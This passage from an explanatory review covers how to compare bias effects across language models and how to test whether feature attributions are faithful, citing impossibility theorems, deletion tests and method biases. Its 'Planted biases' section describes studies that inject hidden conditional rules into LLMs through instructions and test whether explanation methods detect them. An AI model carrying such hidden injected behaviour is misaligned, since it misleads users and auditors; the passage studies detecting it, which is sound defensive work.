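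Huang used the fit to examine three configurations whose word and position effects were near zero:

- **Robust:** GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a pull would be easiest to see. The fit still gave an m of only −0.03.
- **Masked:** Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on just three dilemmas. The fit attributes its small average effects to a strong pull toward "no" (an m/s of −1.2) and a weaker, opposing pull toward the first option (+0.4), both largely hidden by saturation.
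- **Unresolved:** Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had an s of 0.03. It switched so abruptly between near-certain answers that the dilemmas could not determine m precisely.

"Robust" is a little too strong for GPT-5.4-mini. The 95% interval for m runs from −0.12 to +0.09, and Huang acknowledges in the supplement that failing to detect a pull is informative here but doesn't prove there is none. The fit also assumes that the format shifts every stance by the same amount in both directions. The fitted m ranked all 23 configurations in nearly the same order as the simple averages did (rank correlation 0.98), so saturation matters here mainly for interpreting individual results near zero.

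### Putting two models on one scale

Even m isn't a common unit across models, because each model's stance comes from its own ratings. A shift of 0.2 on one model's scale may not be equivalent to a shift of 0.2 on another's.

The choice between m and m/s can also reverse a conclusion about a single model. In Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced m by 59%, yet m/s went from −1.11 to −1.21. With reasoning, the format shifted the stance much less, but the model was also more decisive, so the smaller shift had a slightly larger effect in log-odds. A developer could report that reasoning more than halved the bias, based on m, or that it made no improvement, based on m/s.

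Temperature also affects log-odds, because sampling at temperature T divides them by T. An effect of 0.5 at temperature 1 therefore becomes 1.0 at temperature 0.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using the difference between the model's raw scores for two investment portfolios, before temperature applies. This still requires assuming that a given gain in attractiveness changes the scores equally in every pair of portfolios, and that any position effect is constant. Temperature differences don't explain the variation in Huang's s, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 although every model ran at temperature 1. In two open models, s roughly halved when reasoning was on.

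Comparing an effect with another effect in the same experiment, such as that of a month of work experience in a hiring study or the price change in Mohammadi's edit game, is often more useful than using a universal unit. Gemma 4 31B seems more sensitive to wording than Muse Glimmer when effects are measured in log-odds, since the most influential wording edit had almost twice as large an effect in Gemma. Relative to the effect of the price change, however, the edit's effect was smaller in Gemma, at about 6% compared with 22% in Muse Glimmer. Both the log-odds effect and this ratio are needed because a low ratio can come from a strong response to price as well as a weak response to wording.

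### What a share leaves out

A share of absolute credit ignores whether each credit is positive or negative. Mohammadi counts credit this way because two prices that push equally hard in opposite directions would otherwise add up to zero, as if neither had mattered. But three very different decisions can then have the same share. In this invented example, the cue's share is 20% each time:

| Decision | First fact | Second fact | Cue | Total |
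|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The cue opposes the outcome in decision 1, and nothing has much effect in decision 2. In decision 3 the facts cancel each other out, so the total equals the cue's credit.

A share also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. Mohammadi tested this with the word game, which assigns credit to the pieces of a question about two flights. He divided the same 16 questions in three ways and used Qwen 3.8 27B each time. The last column shows the share that the prices and travel times would get if every piece had credit of the same size.

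| Players | Median attribute share | Share with equal credits |
|---|---|---|
| 49: every word separate | 19.1% | 8% |
| 10: each price or time grouped with the words around it | 40.8% | 40% |
| 5: the four prices and times, and everything else as one player | 64.7% | 80% |

With ten players, the share rises partly because a phrase such as "costs $200" also gets the credit for "costs". With five players, opposing credits can cancel within the player that holds all the other words. Two words with credits of +0.6 and −0.5 add 1.1 to the sum of absolute credits separately, but could add as little as 0.1 if grouped. Grouping also changes how Shapley's rule splits the interactions.

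Changing the placeholder for missing words or the scale of the answer mattered much less. Across eight such alternatives, the median share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. The definition of an attribute did matter, since the share rose above half when he also counted words common to all the questions, such as "flights" and the option labels. These checks cover only one model, but they show that a share of 20% in one study and 40% in another may differ only because of the grouping. To compare models, he used words as players because each model splits text into tokens differently.

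### Aligning the reference

Contributions are also comparable only when they are measured from the same reference. A regression's constant, which measures the default tendency, changes with the reference, as in the first loan example. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) therefore leaves the constant out of its equation.

Subtracting the model's answer to a blank version of each prompt can also make results from different prompts comparable, just as it corrects for default answers. Suppose two application forms contain the same facts, and the model's log-odds of approval are 1.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. If the log-odds for the blank forms are 0.4 and −0.8, the facts add 1.2 in both cases, and the whole difference between the answers comes from the forms themselves.

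Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use null subtraction for models that answer questions about images. Asked about the colour of bananas that are visibly not yellow, such a model might still answer "yellow" because of what it learned from text. The players are the words of the question and regions of the image. The value of a coalition S is

v(S) = KL(text-only answer, null answer) − KL(text-only answer, answer given S)

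Here KL is the divergence that Felicio tested, and each "answer" is a set of probabilities. The null answer is the model's answer when all the players are hidden. A positive value means the players in S bring the answer closer to the one the model would give without the image.

Subtracting each sample's own null value makes every sample start from zero, even if its prompt template differs. This doesn't change any player's credit, because Shapley values depend only on differences between coalitions' values. With the subtraction, the credits sum to the value of the full prompt, measured as a change from that sample's starting point.

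The number of players also varies, because an image can take up over a thousand tokens. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues therefore group image tokens into regions and average the credits separately for text and image before combining them into a language prior bias (LPB) score. A high LPB means that the text moves the answer toward the one the model gives from text alone, and the image does little to counter this. Averaging corrects for the unequal numbers, but it makes the score depend on the size of the regions. Cutting the image into twice as many regions with the same total credit would halve the image's average.

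In all nine models tested, LPB was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. But Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues warn against ranking models by their average LPB. Null subtraction gives the models a common zero, but the scale of the KL values still depends on each model's own text-only answer. For instance, Tarsier-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B were both right 68.65% of the time, but their averages were −0.060 and −0.371.

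### Shares of variance and the cases behind them

In three recent studies, the choice of model accounted for 1.5%, 30.0% and 66.7% of the variance. The figures differ so widely mainly because each study varied a different set of factors besides the model.

The 1.5% comes from *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), in which four models filled in depression questionnaires as simulated patients from 120 demographic groups. Demographic details accounted for 70.3% of the variance. But Keough made every group equally common, so half of the simulated patients were transgender, compared with under 1% of US adults. Keough also averaged 30 answers to each prompt before dividing up the variance, which removed most of the random variation from the total. That variation was large, with a third of the patients changing severity category between two answers to the same prompt.

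The 30.0% comes from *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), where models rated real people. Differences between the people accounted for only 10.5% of the variance, compared with 56.7% for differences between essays in Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring. This doesn't show that models are better at judging essays than depression, because the depression study deliberately varied the prompt template and answer format, and Sunkavalli's essays covered the whole range of human scores. The interaction between model and format alone accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the depression study.

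The 66.7% figure comes from *DEPART* (2026), which analyzed accuracy on language-understanding benchmarks in several languages. *DEPART* also shows that an effect can be larger in one group of benchmarks than in another yet account for a smaller share of the variance. The remaining differences between languages had a standard deviation of 0.017 and made up 1.5% of the variance in one group, compared with 0.018 and 1.4% in the other.

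A factor's share also depends on which variance the total includes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two models rewrite 1,000 complaints for 36 personas and measured the probability that Jev, one of the decision models Havinga tested, would choose a monetary remedy. Persona effects that both rewriting models produced accounted for 1.58% of the variance within complaints, and differences between the rewriting models accounted for 47.1%. If differences between complaints made up, say, 80% of all the variance, the persona's share of the whole would be about 0.3%.

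Variance also exaggerates the contrast between large and small sources because it squares their effects. The 47.1% share is 30 times the 1.58% share, but the ratio of their standard deviations is about 5.5 to 1.

Pooling models can also hide effects. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the language that made a model most cooperative differed from model to model, so averaging over the models hid much of the effect of language. Payoff size also had an average effect, but its interaction with the model accounted for three times as much variance.

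### What a study has to report

Publishing the probability, count or score for every prompt, with and without the change, is most useful because other researchers can then convert the result into whichever unit they need. They can't convert a summary such as "+0.5 log-odds" into approvals without the starting probabilities, or a flip rate into log-odds without knowing how many cases were close. Papers that report flips should also give their direction and how often repeating an identical prompt changes the decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting this rate separately for each type of decision, with the compared conditions run in a random, interleaved order.

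A study that divides credit should report at least the four items Mohammadi lists: the players, the reference, the scale and the uncertainty. If it reports shares, it should also give the signed credits and their total. A study that reports a standardised effect or a share of variance should state which differences are in the denominator and give the standard deviations in the original units. It should also describe how the cases were chosen and give results for each model before pooling them.

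Every figure should be accompanied by the model version, temperature, reasoning setting and answer format. If reasoning was on, the number of reasoning tokens actually used should also be included, because some models skip reasoning on most calls.

A result near zero should be reported with the smallest effect the study could have detected. Young and Matthews do this for each estimate in their audit of pain treatment. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant, but this is stronger evidence against an effect in some settings than in others. Earlier research had found a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions. After collecting more data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring. In lending and medical triage, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either.

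Comparisons between settings should also use the same cases. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the rating of Black applicants relative to White ones changed by 0.01 points on the same applications. It seemed to drop by 0.32 points when the two groups had different applications, because those with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 points under the original wording compared with 3.39 for those with White names.

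## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

Reporting the unit and the reference makes two contributions comparable, but both could still be wrong. Suppose a bank's audit puts the contribution of an applicant's surname at −0.6 in log-odds. Nobody can read the true figure from inside the model. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness. These measures rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions drawn from them can vary with the model and the task.

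Part of the difficulty is that a figure like −0.6 can express several claims, which need different tests.

| What the bank might mean | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All the credits add up to the decision's score minus the reference's | Add them up | Any arbitrary split can add up too |
| The credit is stable | Repeat the calculation with new samples and equivalent wordings | A method can repeat the same mistake |
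| The credit predicts what a change would do | Make the change and compare | The change may leave unnatural text |
| The credit belongs to a trait, such as ethnicity, and not just to this surname | Try other cues for the trait, and similar edits that don't signal it | The cues may share another trait, such as class |

The first two tests can expose errors, such as sampling noise, but they don't show that the credits have anything to do with how the model works. A method that always gave the whole score to the first word of the prompt would pass both perfectly. Methods also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

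The bank probably cares most about prediction, because it wants to know what would happen if it removed surnames. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in terms of prediction, with two conditions. The credits must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the kind of input those changes create. The auditors might then claim that replacing the surname with any of fifty common ones raises the log-odds by 0.6, give or take 0.1.

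### Why credits can add up and still mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can fail completely at such predictions. The methods in this class have two properties:

- **Complete:** the credits add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the reference inputs.
- **Linear:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

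Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular family of methods for calculating Shapley values.

Take a model that adds up one function of income, one of debt and so on. The two properties then allow only one credit for income, which is the income function's value for this applicant minus its value at the reference. What the function does just above the applicant's income has no effect on the credit. Here are four invented models, for an applicant who earns $50,000 and a reference income of $20,000:

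| Model | Change in log-odds per extra $1,000 | Credit for income | Effect of a $5,000 raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 throughout | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| B | +0.10 up to $40,000, then −0.05 | +1.5 | −0.25 |
| C | +0.06 up to $45,000, then 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| D | −0.05 up to $35,000, then +0.05 | 0 | +0.25 |

Income gets the same credit in models A, B and C, but a raise would help the applicant under A, hurt under B and make no difference under C. Model D responds to the raise in the same way as A, but income gets no credit in D. A reversed response like B's is plausible, since Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to freelancers' rates this way in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues.

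The general proof uses the same idea. For any credit and any behaviour near the applicant's income, there is a model that has both, because one can change the function at incomes further from the applicant's until it gives that credit. Someone who sees only the credit therefore can't reliably tell a model that rewards a raise from one that penalises it. If a rule correctly identifies models that reward a raise with probability p, then by the theorem it correctly identifies those that penalise it with probability at most 1 − p, which is no better than random guessing.

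These are worst-case probabilities over every model in a flexible class, so the theorem doesn't show that credits usually mislead. If the function is a straight line, dividing the credit by the distance from the reference gives the exact effect of each extra dollar. But errors can be common even among simple curves. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with −0.8 and 0.8 as equally likely reference inputs. The credit is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. For a = 1, the credit is −0.64, although increasing x would raise the output. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, the credit and the slope have opposite signs about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for such functions between 25% and 50%, which holds if the reference inputs average zero, as they do here.

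They also tested neural networks, none of them language models, on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responded to the feature at all. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but not on the images.

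*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exactly calculated Shapley values can be nonzero for a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and zero for a relevant one. A feature that the model never uses always has a value of zero, so an irrelevant feature with a nonzero value must matter for other inputs.

### The same gap in a prompt

The theorem assumes that a feature can take many values, as income can. A sentence that is either present or absent has only two, with no values between them where the function could vary. But interactions between features can produce the same gap. Model 1 below is the earlier example of an income and an employer's letter, and Model 2 is new.

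| Change in log-odds | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income alone | +1 | +4 |
| Letter alone | 0 | +3 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |
| Shapley values (income, letter) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Removing the income from the full application | −3 | 0 |
| Removing the letter from the full application | −2 | +1 |

The Shapley values are identical, but an applicant who left out the letter would lose 2 under Model 1 and gain 1 under Model 2.

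Running the changed prompt avoids this problem because it measures the effect itself. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluation can show whether an output responds to a feature. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate L. If it moves by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, it must also differ from its original value over a stretch around that point, and random test values will eventually land there. The probability that n tests miss the effect is (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ, and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five tests miss it about 8% of the time. The number of tests needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

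Testing the effect of removing a surname is a much smaller task, which takes only two prompts per applicant if the model's probabilities are available. The result applies only to that edit, so a bank with hundreds of possible edits might still use credits to decide which to test first. This could mislead the bank, because word credits were a poor guide to which rewordings mattered in Mohammadi's flight questions.

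### Rankings of correlated features

A newer impossibility result concerns rankings, such as a list of the most important reasons for a refusal. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. "Complete" has a different meaning here, namely that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. A faithful ranking agrees with a model's attribution scores, and a stable one is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce. (They also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist. But SHAP has both, and the theorem is about what one can infer from such methods.)

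The proof uses two features that carry much of the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions of about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie between interchangeable features.

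The argument needs two models that rank the features in opposite orders, so it doesn't apply to a bank that uses one fixed language model. Caraker and colleagues list a procedure that yields a single model as an exception. The theorem becomes relevant when the developer releases a new version, or when a researcher generalises from one model to all language models. Few people can retrain a large language model 25 times, so in practice the bank would have to repeat its audit on the new version. Even for a single model, "faithful" here means only that the ranking matches the attribution scores, which may still predict nothing.

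### Deletion tests and unfamiliar text

Researchers usually test word credits by deleting words. To measure comprehensiveness, they remove the words with the most credit and check how much the answer changes. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those words and check how well they preserve the answer.

Deleting words from a loan application leaves text unlike the model's usual input, so the answer may change because the text is broken, regardless of what the missing words meant. A softer test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the embeddings of the other words to zero.

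*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) found a flaw in the softer test. A method that assigns higher scores on average keeps more of the text, which helps to preserve the answer. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores beat all six existing methods in the comparison.

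The paper's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen to give each method the same average. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. Taking square roots (α = 1/2) gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45. The words' ranking by score doesn't change, but the test now keeps 45% of them on average. The researchers repeated the test at target averages from 5% to 95%.

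With this correction, random scores came last for sufficiency in both models, averaged over five datasets. For comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight methods in one model and two in the other. Most methods beat random scores only at targets above about 50%. The paper leaves open whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

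Text with zeroed embeddings is still unnatural. Replacing one plausible detail with another, as in the randomised résumés, is a better test where possible, because a résumé with two years of experience is as ordinary as one with ten.

### Biases of the methods themselves

Researchers can also test an attribution method on data where no input feature predicts the label. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two small text classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 tokens with random labels. Some strings consisted only of full stops and commas. The classifiers performed at chance level. Over many strings, an unbiased method should therefore give each position the most credit about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured departures from this on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1.

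On the strings of full stops and commas, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the string. Integrated gradients had much less position bias, at 0.11 for BERT and 0.16 for ModernBERT, but somewhat favoured full stops over commas in ModernBERT.

The methods showed different patterns of position bias for the same classifier. In all six combinations of classifier and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the most position bias. The classifiers could have caused some of this bias, because training on random labels might make them respond to position arbitrarily, but that should produce the same pattern in every method.

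The bias persisted when there was something to learn. In a second experiment, the classifiers detected statements about causes almost perfectly. Each text contained three sentences, and the researchers used every order of them, so the most influential sentence should have come first, second and last equally often. For BERT, the attributions still leaned slightly toward the last sentence.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method on the random data, so these standard tests didn't reveal the bias. BERT and ModernBERT are far smaller than current language models and work differently, so the same methods may have other biases when applied to current models.

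### Agreement between methods

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) suggests that agreement among most methods is not a reason to trust an attribution, even though the methods that stood out were the most biased. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, into a list of features. They then trained a simple network to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient each divided the network's predictions among 116 features. To measure causal effects, the researchers changed each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this shifted the model's log-odds of "wonderful" versus "awful" as the next word.

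The methods' importance rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they correlated with the size of the causal effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not significant.

Part of this gap comes from the design, because the methods explained the added network while the interventions measured GPT-2's output, and the added network and GPT-2 may rely on different features. Still, the methods' results could agree and be wrong about GPT-2, because the methods use related formulas and the same reference data.

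Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the cause of a change in output was known. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP identified the affected features fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, its AUC was 0.52, close to chance, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. This matters when a decision depends on missing information. If a model refuses a loan because the application lacks an employer's letter, a method that credits only the words present can't show that reason.

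### Planted biases

Planting a bias gives researchers a known answer on a larger scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with hidden instructions. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) planted whole rules. Five models from OpenAI and Meta rated thousands of topics on 11 qualities, such as how common or controversial they are, and then wrote an explanation of each topic. Sovrano added instructions that applied only to topics with certain ratings. One simple rule was to explain less common topics in a single sentence. Other rules applied only to topics with a combination of ratings, such as low commonness and fairly high positivity. The hardest rule applied to topics rated 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity, but not 2 or 4.

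The methods had to recover these rules from the ratings and from properties of the explanations, such as their length. RuleFit, an existing method, builds many candidate rules with decision trees and uses LASSO to keep the useful ones. Sovrano's new method, RuleSHAP, uses Shapley values to direct the search toward influential ratings. Across 14 planted triggers and five models, RuleFit ranked the exact rule first in 22 of 70 cases (31.4%) and RuleSHAP in 40 (57.1%). The table splits these results by how complex the planted rules were. SHAP alone can only rank the ratings involved, so its column shows how well it did at that easier task.

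| Planted rules | RuleFit | SHAP (ratings only) | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 40% | 40% | 66% |
| Combined conditions | 32% | 40% | 72% |
| Combined conditions, plus one with gaps | 26% | 36% | 40% |

This is good evidence that RuleSHAP is better than RuleFit at finding rules of this kind, but the test conditions favoured both methods. Sovrano wrote the rules using the same ratings that the methods received, whereas a real bias could depend on something nobody thought to rate. Exact recovery also doesn't penalise false alarms, and RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. Repeating the test with no planted rule would help show how many of these rules to believe.

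An instruction isn't perfect ground truth either, because a model may not follow it. Under the simple rule, the correlation between how common a topic was and how long its explanation was came to only 0.15 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. A method that failed to find the rule in that model might have been describing its behaviour correctly.

### An exact answer to a different question

Defenders of attribution methods reply that a credit answers one particular question exactly, and fails when people use it to answer a different one. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method makes assumptions, so it usually makes little sense to ask which of two methods is correct. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that one model has many Shapley values because researchers can set up the game in different ways, even though the Shapley rule itself has been proven unique.

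*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) illustrates the point with a model whose score is x₁ − x₂². A person with x₂ = 4 loses 16 points from the second term. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the reference population, the average loss is 13, so the Shapley value of x₂ is −3. If the spread is from 2 to 8, the average loss is 28, and the Shapley value is +12. Both values correctly compare this person with a population, but neither shows whether the person should try to raise x₂. In both cases, a small increase would lower the score at a rate of 8 points per unit.

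Similarly, the credit of +1.5 in the income example is exactly how much better this applicant does than one who earns $20,000, and it is wrong only as a prediction of what a raise would do.

This reply is mathematically sound, but it doesn't justify many of the ways people use attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of patients' survival. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that the underlying game doesn't match the uses people propose for it, except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. A defender could even call the position bias of plain gradients an exact answer, since a gradient correctly measures the slope at each word, but that answer would be of little use to a bank.

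A bank that has to explain a refusal may still need to divide the decision among its causes. It could compare the application with a similar one that the model approved, following the advice on references in *The Explanation Game*. It could then change the details with the largest attributions, one at a time and together, and check whether the model approves the loan.
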